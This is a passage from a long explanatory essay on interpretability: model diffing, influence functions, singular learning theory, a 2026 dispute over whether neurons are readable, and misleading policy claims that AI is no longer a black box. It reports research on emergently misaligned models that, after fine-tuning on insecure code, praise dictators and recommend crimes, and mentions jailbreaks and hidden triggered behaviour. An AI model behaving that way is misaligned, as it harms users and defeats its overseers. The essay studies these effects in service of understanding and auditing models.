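These results do not explain why fine-tuning so easily makes a model generally harmful. The explanation presumably lies in the model's original training, which involves far more text than fine-tuning.

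### Reading the training data from the activations

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which researchers call model diffing, can reveal what it was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled that data. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice started to promote high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

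The researchers gave such activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Most of these models had learned false facts, and six were emergently misaligned. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models after sending five prompts to each. An agent without the activation results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

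The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. All the examples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the fine-tuned models predicted their training data less well, but two of the three models they tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

The method works much less well when the training is more varied. When the fine-tuning data was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, and the broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic test cases. Even a clear trace shows only what the training was about and doesn't explain how the new weights produce the behaviour.

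### Influence functions: which examples changed the model

Vetter and colleagues tried to find out where persona features come from by ranking a million web pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages often described villains, domination and manipulation. The ranking does not show that a model learned the features from such pages, because a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The pages also came from a public collection, because the models' training data is secret.

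They also fine-tuned models on the top pages, but this did not reliably produce coherent misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that an AI model wrote from the same material did, at rates of up to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs based on random pages. Human writing can still cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues produced it with human answers from a chemistry forum, and the most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted ones.

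An influence function addresses the causal question that matching cannot. It estimates how the trained weights, and therefore a particular output, would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The basic formula is

change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹ × gradient of the example's loss

The gradient shows how the example pushes on each weight, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the final weights. If the loss curves sharply, adding one more example changes the weights little, because even a small change would noticeably raise the loss on the other examples.

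Suppose a model has a single weight, which it gives as its answer to every input, and the training examples have the answers 2, 4 and 9. Training minimises half the squared error, which makes the weight equal to the average answer, 5. The answer 9 is 4 above the weight, and the three examples together give a curvature of 3, so the estimated influence of that example is 4 / 3 = 1.33. Removing it should lower the weight to about 3.67, but retraining without it gives 3. The estimate is usually better when each example is a small part of a large dataset.

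For a language model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used an approximation to rank five million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions but rarely the answers to simple mathematical problems. They differed from one factual question to the next, whereas the same documents tended to influence many mathematical problems of one type, often because they demonstrated a method for solving them.

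This is evidence about where an ability came from, but it does not describe the mechanism that the documents produced. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the estimates were poor in most of its tests, partly because of the approximations and partly because a change in a model's weights does not always correspond to a change in its behaviour.

### Developmental interpretability: stages of training

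Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. It relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different sets of weights give the same outputs, as in the small network that returns the larger of two numbers.

The theory measures how much room there is around a solution. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume they fill shrinks roughly in proportion to

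ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. For one weight w with a loss of w², the loss is below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means a flatter minimum, where the weights need less precision, and in that sense a simpler solution.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this coefficient throughout the training of a small language model. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages. The model first learned which tokens often follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and later formed attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The coefficient shows that something in the model has become more or less complex, but not what, so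 the researchers had to identify these abilities by other means. They call the link between the coefficient and the stages suggestive.

A related kind of flatness does not seem to explain why Qwen2.5-14B turns harmful so easily. Nadaf measured how the loss changes along the model's persona directions. If the loss were unusually flat there, growing like w⁴ instead of w², fine-tuning could move the model along these directions with little increase in loss. The measured exponent was 2.00, the same as for random directions, and the loss curved about seven times as much as it did along random directions.

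The two approaches can also work together. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses singular learning theory to argue that a training example's influence depends on the stage of training, and finds that this influence can change sign. An example that helps a model with a task early in training may hinder it later, and an influence function applied only to the finished model would not show this change.

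### Lillicrap and Kording's argument for studying training

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that studying how a network is trained is a better way to understand it than studying its finished weights. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the architecture and learning rule of a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain its knowledge of many kinds of object. A person can understand the code far more easily than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the same may be true of brains, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

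Emergent misalignment provides some support for this view. One short explanation is that the model learned from flawed code whose author did not admit the flaws, and the educational control tests this by changing only the data. An explanation of the same difference in terms of the weights would probably be much longer.

The main objection is that a training history does not show what the finished model will do on a new input. Betley and colleagues knew the architecture, the learning rule and every fine-tuning example, yet they found the effect by accident. Small differences in the history can also change the result substantially. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same starting model on the same insecure code, but the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 0.3 to 10.4 per cent depending on the rank of the adapter and whether they trained all the weights. Rerunning the training and testing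 the resulting model would show only how it answers the questions in the test.

Li and colleagues have partly answered this objection. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's activations on a prompt were from its average activations on the training examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is impressive for a prediction that needs no access to the fine-tuned model, but the correlation is this strong partly because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best.

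The prediction failed when the researchers added a few random tokens to the end of a prompt. The tokens barely changed the prompt's meaning, but they could change the harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100, and the distance from the training data was almost useless for predicting whether harmfulness would rise or fall. A direction that the researchers had fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers on other prompts predicted this better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

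## A 2026 claim that individual neurons are readable

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because a language model's own neurons seemed too muddled to read. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped spread that view as a coauthor of *Zoom In*, but in October 2026 he announced that he no longer held it. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

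Within a day or so, the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) covered the essay under a headline that translates as "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons clearly visible". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. The headline greatly overstates the essay's claim. The essay and Hilton's figure could both be right, because describing a neuron is much easier than explaining a model.

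### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*, that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a network has to represent six things but has only four neurons, A, B, C and D. It can give each thing its own pair:

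| Thing in the picture | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Cat | A and B |
| Car | A and C |
| Guitar | A and D |
| Bridge | B and C |
| Teapot | B and D |
| Volcano | C and D |

If an active neuron has an activation of 1, a later neuron can detect cats by computing ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 for a cat and 0 for any of the other five things. But someone who looks only at neuron A will see it respond to cats, cars and guitars. The scheme also fails when a cat appears in front of a volcano, because together they activate all four neurons and the later neurons detect all six things. Superposition therefore suits things that rarely occur together.

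Under this hypothesis, the mix of features a neuron responds to is arbitrary. The network would work just as well if guitars and teapots swapped pairs, so knowing which features share a neuron is almost no help in understanding how the network works. Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that researchers have to untie before they can study it. A sparse autoencoder is meant to do this by recovering the six features from the four neurons, and the replacement models used to trace Claude's intermediate steps are based on the same idea.

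Early attempts to read the neurons of language models went badly. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. In an OpenAI project that he started, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

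### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars both contain. According to Leiphone, the neuron also responds to the pointed face of a fox and to V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, while round outlines suppress it. The original researchers relied partly on images generated to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, these images tended to include whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects.

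Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that introduced superposition to many researchers. *Zoom In* showed a car detector feeding into a set of dog neurons and interpreted this as the network storing the car signal wherever it had room. This storage is useful only if later neurons recover the signal, as ReLU(A + B − 1) does for cats. He says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this type. In Leiphone's account, the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera.

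These two cases do not explain why almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, its late layers were still messy.

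His experiments with size are a better test of superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things into the same ones. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Leiphone describes a more extreme experiment in which he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The ten were still readable, and one responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten earlier neurons that each detected curves at a particular angle. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons alone does not force an image network into superposition, but language models have far more to represent.

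Some neurons do respond to odd mixtures of things. Cammarata attributes this to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a developing neuron comes to detect things related to those it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person can find a chain of links between almost any two things after the fact, so such explanations could be mistaken. Cammarata reduced this risk by watching neurons grow during training, which shows the order in which the links formed.

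### Poles, and the 90 per cent figure

In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. If the gate is 2, the activation is 6 when the other number is 3 and −6 when it is −3. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts what a positive one would add. A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations, and they can have different functions.

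From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that:

- roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7 per cent have two related jobs
- 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and for some of those the two jobs would be different.

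The figure also depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He does not think a single score matters much, but kept this one because early reviewers felt lost without a number. A sensible description is limited evidence by itself, for the reasons given in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

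### What the companion paper measured

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, relied less on judgement. It appeared on 10 November and covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons active (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which shows that the model depends mostly on its strongest activations for each token. The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the result does not mean that 92 per cent of the neurons are useless. Having fewer important activations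 per token makes the model easier to study, but those activations could still be impossible to interpret.

A model can also become much less capable when its loss rises only slightly. Bushnaq (2024) warned about this in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, noting that sparse autoencoders often made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

The test also did not change the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons when these are included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 per cent limited the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

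inneratom-ai then applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
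| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Next, Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in words, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "western American states" would do well, because few random passages mention any of those states. Testing the description on passages about Utah would show that it is too broad.

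A model with 95 per cent accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when it predicts that a neuron will fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the model misclassifies 5 per cent of the passages where the neuron fires and 5 per cent of those where it doesn't. The model would then make about 50 wrong predictions of firing for every correct one.

A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron fires at each token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the test could have repaired. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, for example, and at most 0.008 of that increase could be reversed, the simulation would reverse about 0.006. This is more impressive than the detection result, because the description has to capture how strongly the neuron fires as well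 as whether it does. But the result applies to strong activations, and it doesn't show what would happen if simulations replaced many neurons together.

The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This would be hard to do with a description that only fit examples already seen. But the result shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, not everything that activates it.

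Tigges and colleagues went beyond describing activations. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The Colorado neuron, which is a real example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

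### Support and doubts from other researchers

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached similar conclusions in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only if one ignores its output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

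They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so they can be read, but each one shows only part of how the model recalls it.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. She also notes that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, while superposition would suggest more parts than neurons. If she is right, the neurons may be readable while the connections between neurons in different layers remain hard to read, because those connections pass through the residual stream.

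The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like the tests repeated on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, and unexpected behaviour is a large part of why people want to understand models. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

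Readable neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

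### How "most neurons" became "not a black box"

MIT Technology Review covered the essay on 19 October. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of that coverage, gives the main replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton gave his figure of 0.01 per cent and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

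All three responded before the companion paper came out. Its measurements weaken Potts's first complaint more than his second, since a description of each neuron does not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata conceded much of this to MIT Technology Review, saying that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

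The exaggeration happened in several steps, and Leiphone's headline contains most of them. The 99 per cent figure comes from the last layer of improved image models, but the headline applies it to AI in general. The article itself gives the correct source and explains that "clean" does not mean one job per neuron.

DeepTech (深科技), another Chinese outlet, asked in its headline whether AI was about to crack its own black box, and reported that 90 per cent of neurons' functions can be explained. The figure at least comes from a language model, but DeepTech changed poles to neurons. It also changed "has one main job" to "can be explained", even though someone can know a neuron's job without knowing how the weights make it do that job.

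South Africa's TechCentral was more careful. Van Rooyen's *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (2026) warned that local experts considered the findings unverified. That was fair on 6 November, four days before the companion paper. The 90 per cent figure still has no outside check, though inneratom-ai has promised one.

Cammarata's title made the exaggeration easier. "Already clean" sounds like a verdict on whole networks, but the only network he says he mostly understands is the improved version of InceptionV1. The work also attracted business interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

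Calling a model a "black box" can mean that nobody can look inside it or that nobody has finished understanding what is there, a distinction Henry (2026) draws in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside, so an open model was never a black box in the first sense, whether or not its neurons are readable. Access to the weights does not bring full understanding, and Henry compares the situation to that of a worm whose 302 neurons researchers mapped in the 1980s and still argue about.

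### Why 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be true

Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neuron poles judged, each separately, to have one main job, whereas Hilton's 0.01 per cent is a share of a model's inner workings. The press summary gives no calculation for Hilton's figure, which is best read as a rough statement of how far the field has to go. His Center's standard is so high that even its network with 432 weights remains unexplained, although some of that network's neurons are readable.

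The number of neurons is part of the difficulty. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token. Describing each one in ten words would take nearly three million words, and the descriptions would still not explain how the neurons combine to produce the prediction. Many of those neurons presumably matter little to any particular question about the model. Researchers at Transluce, according to inneratom-ai, have found small, faithful circuits made of neurons, but each circuit explains only one behaviour.

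Small errors could also add up. If a prediction depends on a chain of ten neurons, and each neuron's description preserves 73 per cent of the signal that reaches it, about 4 per cent would be left at the end. Errors in a real model may not multiply like this, and some may cancel out. Simulating many neurons at once would show how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions capture together.

If the descriptions hold up, they would be most useful for reading the weights, which was Olah's reason for studying activations. With reliable descriptions of the neurons at both ends of a connection, researchers could try to interpret the model's own connections instead of a transcoder's. They would still have to explain the attention heads, which contain none of these neurons.

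## What lawmakers and the public have been told about understanding AI

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden in an open letter that AI models were no longer black boxes. Supporters of AI safety rules often complain that the logic behind a model's conclusions is hidden. The firm replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without naming the advancements. It made similar claims to the UK Parliament and the US Senate. Researchers who study the insides of models called the statement false, and two of the people behind the letter later agreed.

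### The problem that was "solved"

The Senate version is in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). Casado, a partner at the firm, submitted it on 6 December to one of the forums at which senators heard from AI experts. He argued against restrictions on open-source AI, writing that when anyone can read a program's code, thousands or even millions of people search it for flaws, which makes the code safer and heavy regulation unnecessary.

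That is a reasonable argument about source code, but a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and people can't find flaws in those by reading them. Casado answered this objection in one sentence, writing that critics point to the black box but "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". His safety argument depends on that claim. Olah compares a network's weights to a program's binary, which would mean that a company releasing them has published something thousands of people can run and alter but hardly anyone can read.

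Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The evidence uses long stretches of the same text as Casado, with the UK in place of the US, although one sentence still stresses the importance of America's lead in AI.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus", according to *Lies and deception*, an article about the firm's lobbying. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, also quotes him as saying that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". When pressed, Casado acknowledged that the statement was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Other signatories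 included Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by any of them to correct the record with either government.

Researchers may be partly to blame. *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) argued that Anthropic had oversold its work on sparse autoencoders, and that this seemed to have led to a claim in a policy memo that mechanistic interpretability was solved. Readers replied that Anthropic had been open about how much remained to be done, and that the investors were responsible for their own error. Casper thought this basically fair, but still expected claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to contribute to the misconception. That claim cannot have misled Andreessen Horowitz, because Anthropic published it in May 2024, six months after the letter. In November 2023, Anthropic's newest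 result of this kind was on a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

That result also labelled features in the small model's activations, whereas explaining the "logic behind a model's conclusions" requires showing how the weights compute the output. The firm made the stronger claim that the advances ensured the integrity of open-source models. Ensuring that would require knowing what a model does on every input, including one chosen to trigger hidden behaviour. More than a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was a long survey of problems the field had not solved, and its many authors included researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT.

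### "It is only matrix multiplication"

Another common claim, that a language model is only matrix multiplication, is nearly right as a description of the operations, since most of a model's computing is multiplying activations by grids of weights. People who say this are usually objecting to talk of models thinking or planning.

"Only" is a slight overstatement, because a network also needs nonlinearities such as ReLU. Without them, a single matrix could replace the network's successive matrices, just as multiplying by 6 is the same as multiplying by 2 and then by 3.

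The larger problem is that the description fits every network with the same architecture. GPT-4o performed the same kinds of operation before and after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code, but only the fine-tuned version praised dictators. The difference comes from the numbers being multiplied, so saying that the model multiplies matrices can't explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds and getting a lecture on the quantum fields that govern the gears instead of an explanation of how the gears fit together.

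The claim is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model contains anything besides its architecture and weights. It also correctly implies that a person with the weights and a vast amount of time could work out a model's answer by hand. But a model that only does arithmetic can still have intermediate steps. Claude's step from Dallas to Texas is also arithmetic, and when researchers swapped Texas for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

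### "AIs are white boxes"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a different argument in *AI Is Easy to Control*, an essay that also appeared in November 2023. They called neural networks white boxes, an engineering term for systems that a tester can inspect and change internally. A developer can read and rewrite every number in a network, whereas nobody can record or adjust most of the neurons in a living human brain. Gradient descent uses this access to move each weight in the direction that improves the model's score. Belrose and Pope think this makes it hard for a model to harbour a secret plot, because training would tend to repurpose any parts of the network that didn't improve the score.

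This claim is about access and control, so it can be true even if nobody understands large models or can explain what their weights do.

Belrose and Pope are right about access, since ablations, edits and attribution graphs all require it. Their case about control is weaker, because gradient descent corrects only errors that show up in the loss on the training examples. Betley and colleagues chose all of their fine-tuning data, but the resulting model recommended crimes, which they had not intended. Further training may be able to remove such behaviour, but only after someone notices it.

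Whether a model is a white box also depends on what access a person has to it. Someone who uses a closed model through a website can only send text and read the reply. Outside auditors have often had much the same access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) reports that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary external audits had mostly analysed what models output for given inputs, and that anomalous failures are hard to find this way. In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google favoured this kind of input-output testing over direct access to source code.

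In July 2026, Andreessen Horowitz signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in favour of releasing models' weights. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the signatories say that open weights allow many researchers to examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. This is much easier to defend than the 2023 claim, because it requires only that people can examine models, not that they already understand them.

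### "Nobody understands how it works"

The people who run the leading AI companies often say that nobody understands their products. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have made similar admissions.

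Amodei explained that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He compared training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the water, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape of the branches. His complaint is that nobody can say how the weights compute a particular answer, which is true of large models.

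The same essay also describes what researchers had learned, including the route a model takes from "Dallas" to "Austin" and the more than 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. If even a small model contains a billion concepts or more, as he thought it might, those features would be at most about 3 per cent of the total. He also wrote that the vast majority of single neurons in language models looked like an incoherent mixture, which Cammarata disputed in October 2026.

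A strict test of understanding a neural network is whether a person could write its mechanism by hand. Olah and colleagues did this for a curve detector, and the Alignment Research Center did it for a network with ten weights, but nobody can do it for a large language model.

Amodei himself set a lower target, an "MRI for AI" that would reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Such a scan could be useful well before anyone can explain a model's weights, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to explain how it grew.

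These distinctions tend to disappear when the claim reaches a wider audience. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (September 2026) wrote that the world's smartest minds can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it. In support, they quoted Altman's remark that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". But Altman was talking about the consequences of very capable AI, which would be uncertain even if researchers had explained every weight.

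VandeHei and Allen also told readers that interpretability researchers look at the wiring inside a model, which suggests the weights. But their example was a Google DeepMind collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, tools that describe activations or replace some of the wiring with something easier to read.

At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked his audience which group fully understands how modern AIs work. The answer on his slide was "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Henry, who was there to give a talk arguing that AI is not a black box, agreed that no one fully understands how AIs work, since his talk was only about access.

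### "What is the AI thinking?" and "Why is the AI thinking that?"

Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, write that researchers usually study activations, which answers the question "What is the AI thinking?" They say researchers less often study the parameters, which would answer the harder question, "Why is the AI thinking that?"

One of the most impressive results lawmakers and the public had seen by the end of 2024 came from the research lab Transluce. Its researchers asked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and the model chose 9.11. They had already recorded which texts activated each neuron most strongly and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. Some of the strongest activations, especially on the word "bigger", were associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes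 after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded, but points out that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares judge the field against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant and predict with some confidence what changing one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares say interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of this, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

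Their distinction fits much of the research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles all describe activations. The Transluce researchers also described activations. They found that associations with dates and verses contributed to the wrong answer, but they did not find how the weights produced those associations from "9.11".

But a reader of their account would hardly guess that research on weights exists. By early 2025, the period they describe, researchers had read algorithms from the weights of networks that do modular addition. Goodfire has since split a small language model's weights into parts. The Alignment Research Center's account of the network with ten weights comes close to the Deep Blue standard. Their sentence is still accurate because it includes the word "usually", and their low opinion of what has been explained in large models is fair.

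The word "why" causes more trouble. Suppose someone asks why Claude represents Texas while it completes the sentence about Dallas. There are at least three good answers:

- Features for Dallas were active just before, and they activated the features for Texas.
- Certain weights turn a representation of Dallas into one of Texas, in a way that someone could work through step by step.
- The training text often mentioned Dallas and Texas together, so training produced weights that connect them.

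An attribution graph gives the first answer, so work on activations can answer some "why" questions. The second answer explains how the weights work, and nobody has given it in full for Claude. The third answer, which explains why training produced those weights, is plausible in outline, but nobody has traced which texts were responsible.

Researchers can have one of these answers without having the others. For instance, Nanda and colleagues worked out most of the algorithm a network uses for modular addition, but not why training leads the network to use sines and cosines.

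### Activations that became weights

Most people learn about this research from explainers, where it is easy to confuse weights with activations. In September 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten published a helpful survey of interpretability methods. It introduces natural language autoencoders by asking whether an AI can turn a set of activations into natural language and then "turn the natural language into weights again", although the second step actually produces activations.

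The last step actually produces activations, because the reconstructor that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe rebuilds the original activation from its description. This looks like a momentary slip, since the survey starts from activations in the same sentence and defines weights correctly elsewhere.

Saying "weights" instead of "activations" changes the meaning considerably. If the method turned sentences into weights, anyone could rewrite a model by editing a description of it, and the change would affect how the model processed every later input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a rabbit to a mouse in a description, they altered Claude's activations on one prompt and left its weights unchanged.

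### What officials say, and what a regulator could conclude

US officials do not seem to have accepted that the problem was solved. The Senate AI Working Group, which ran the forums, heard from more than 150 experts. In its 2024 roadmap, the group warned that opaque AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. The appendix links to the experts' written statements, including Casado's.

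The White House said in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are poorly understood, and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. It saw this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake, and recommended a government research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan doesn't make any approval depend on interpretability.

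Amodei opposes making companies scan their models, at least for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He would instead have them disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supports limits on chip exports to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of a year or two and so more time for interpretability to mature.

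Some laws already require explanations of individual decisions. Amodei's example is mortgage assessments, where this requirement keeps opaque models out of use. What a regulator could learn from an explanation depends on which question it answers. Imagine a lender whose network scores applicants like this:

score = income − 2 × ReLU(d − 3)

Here d is a number that describes the applicant's district, and the lender approves scores of 8 or more. An applicant with an income of 10 and a d of 2 scores 10 and gets the loan. Another with the same income but a d of 5 scores 10 − 2 × 2 = 6 and does not get it.

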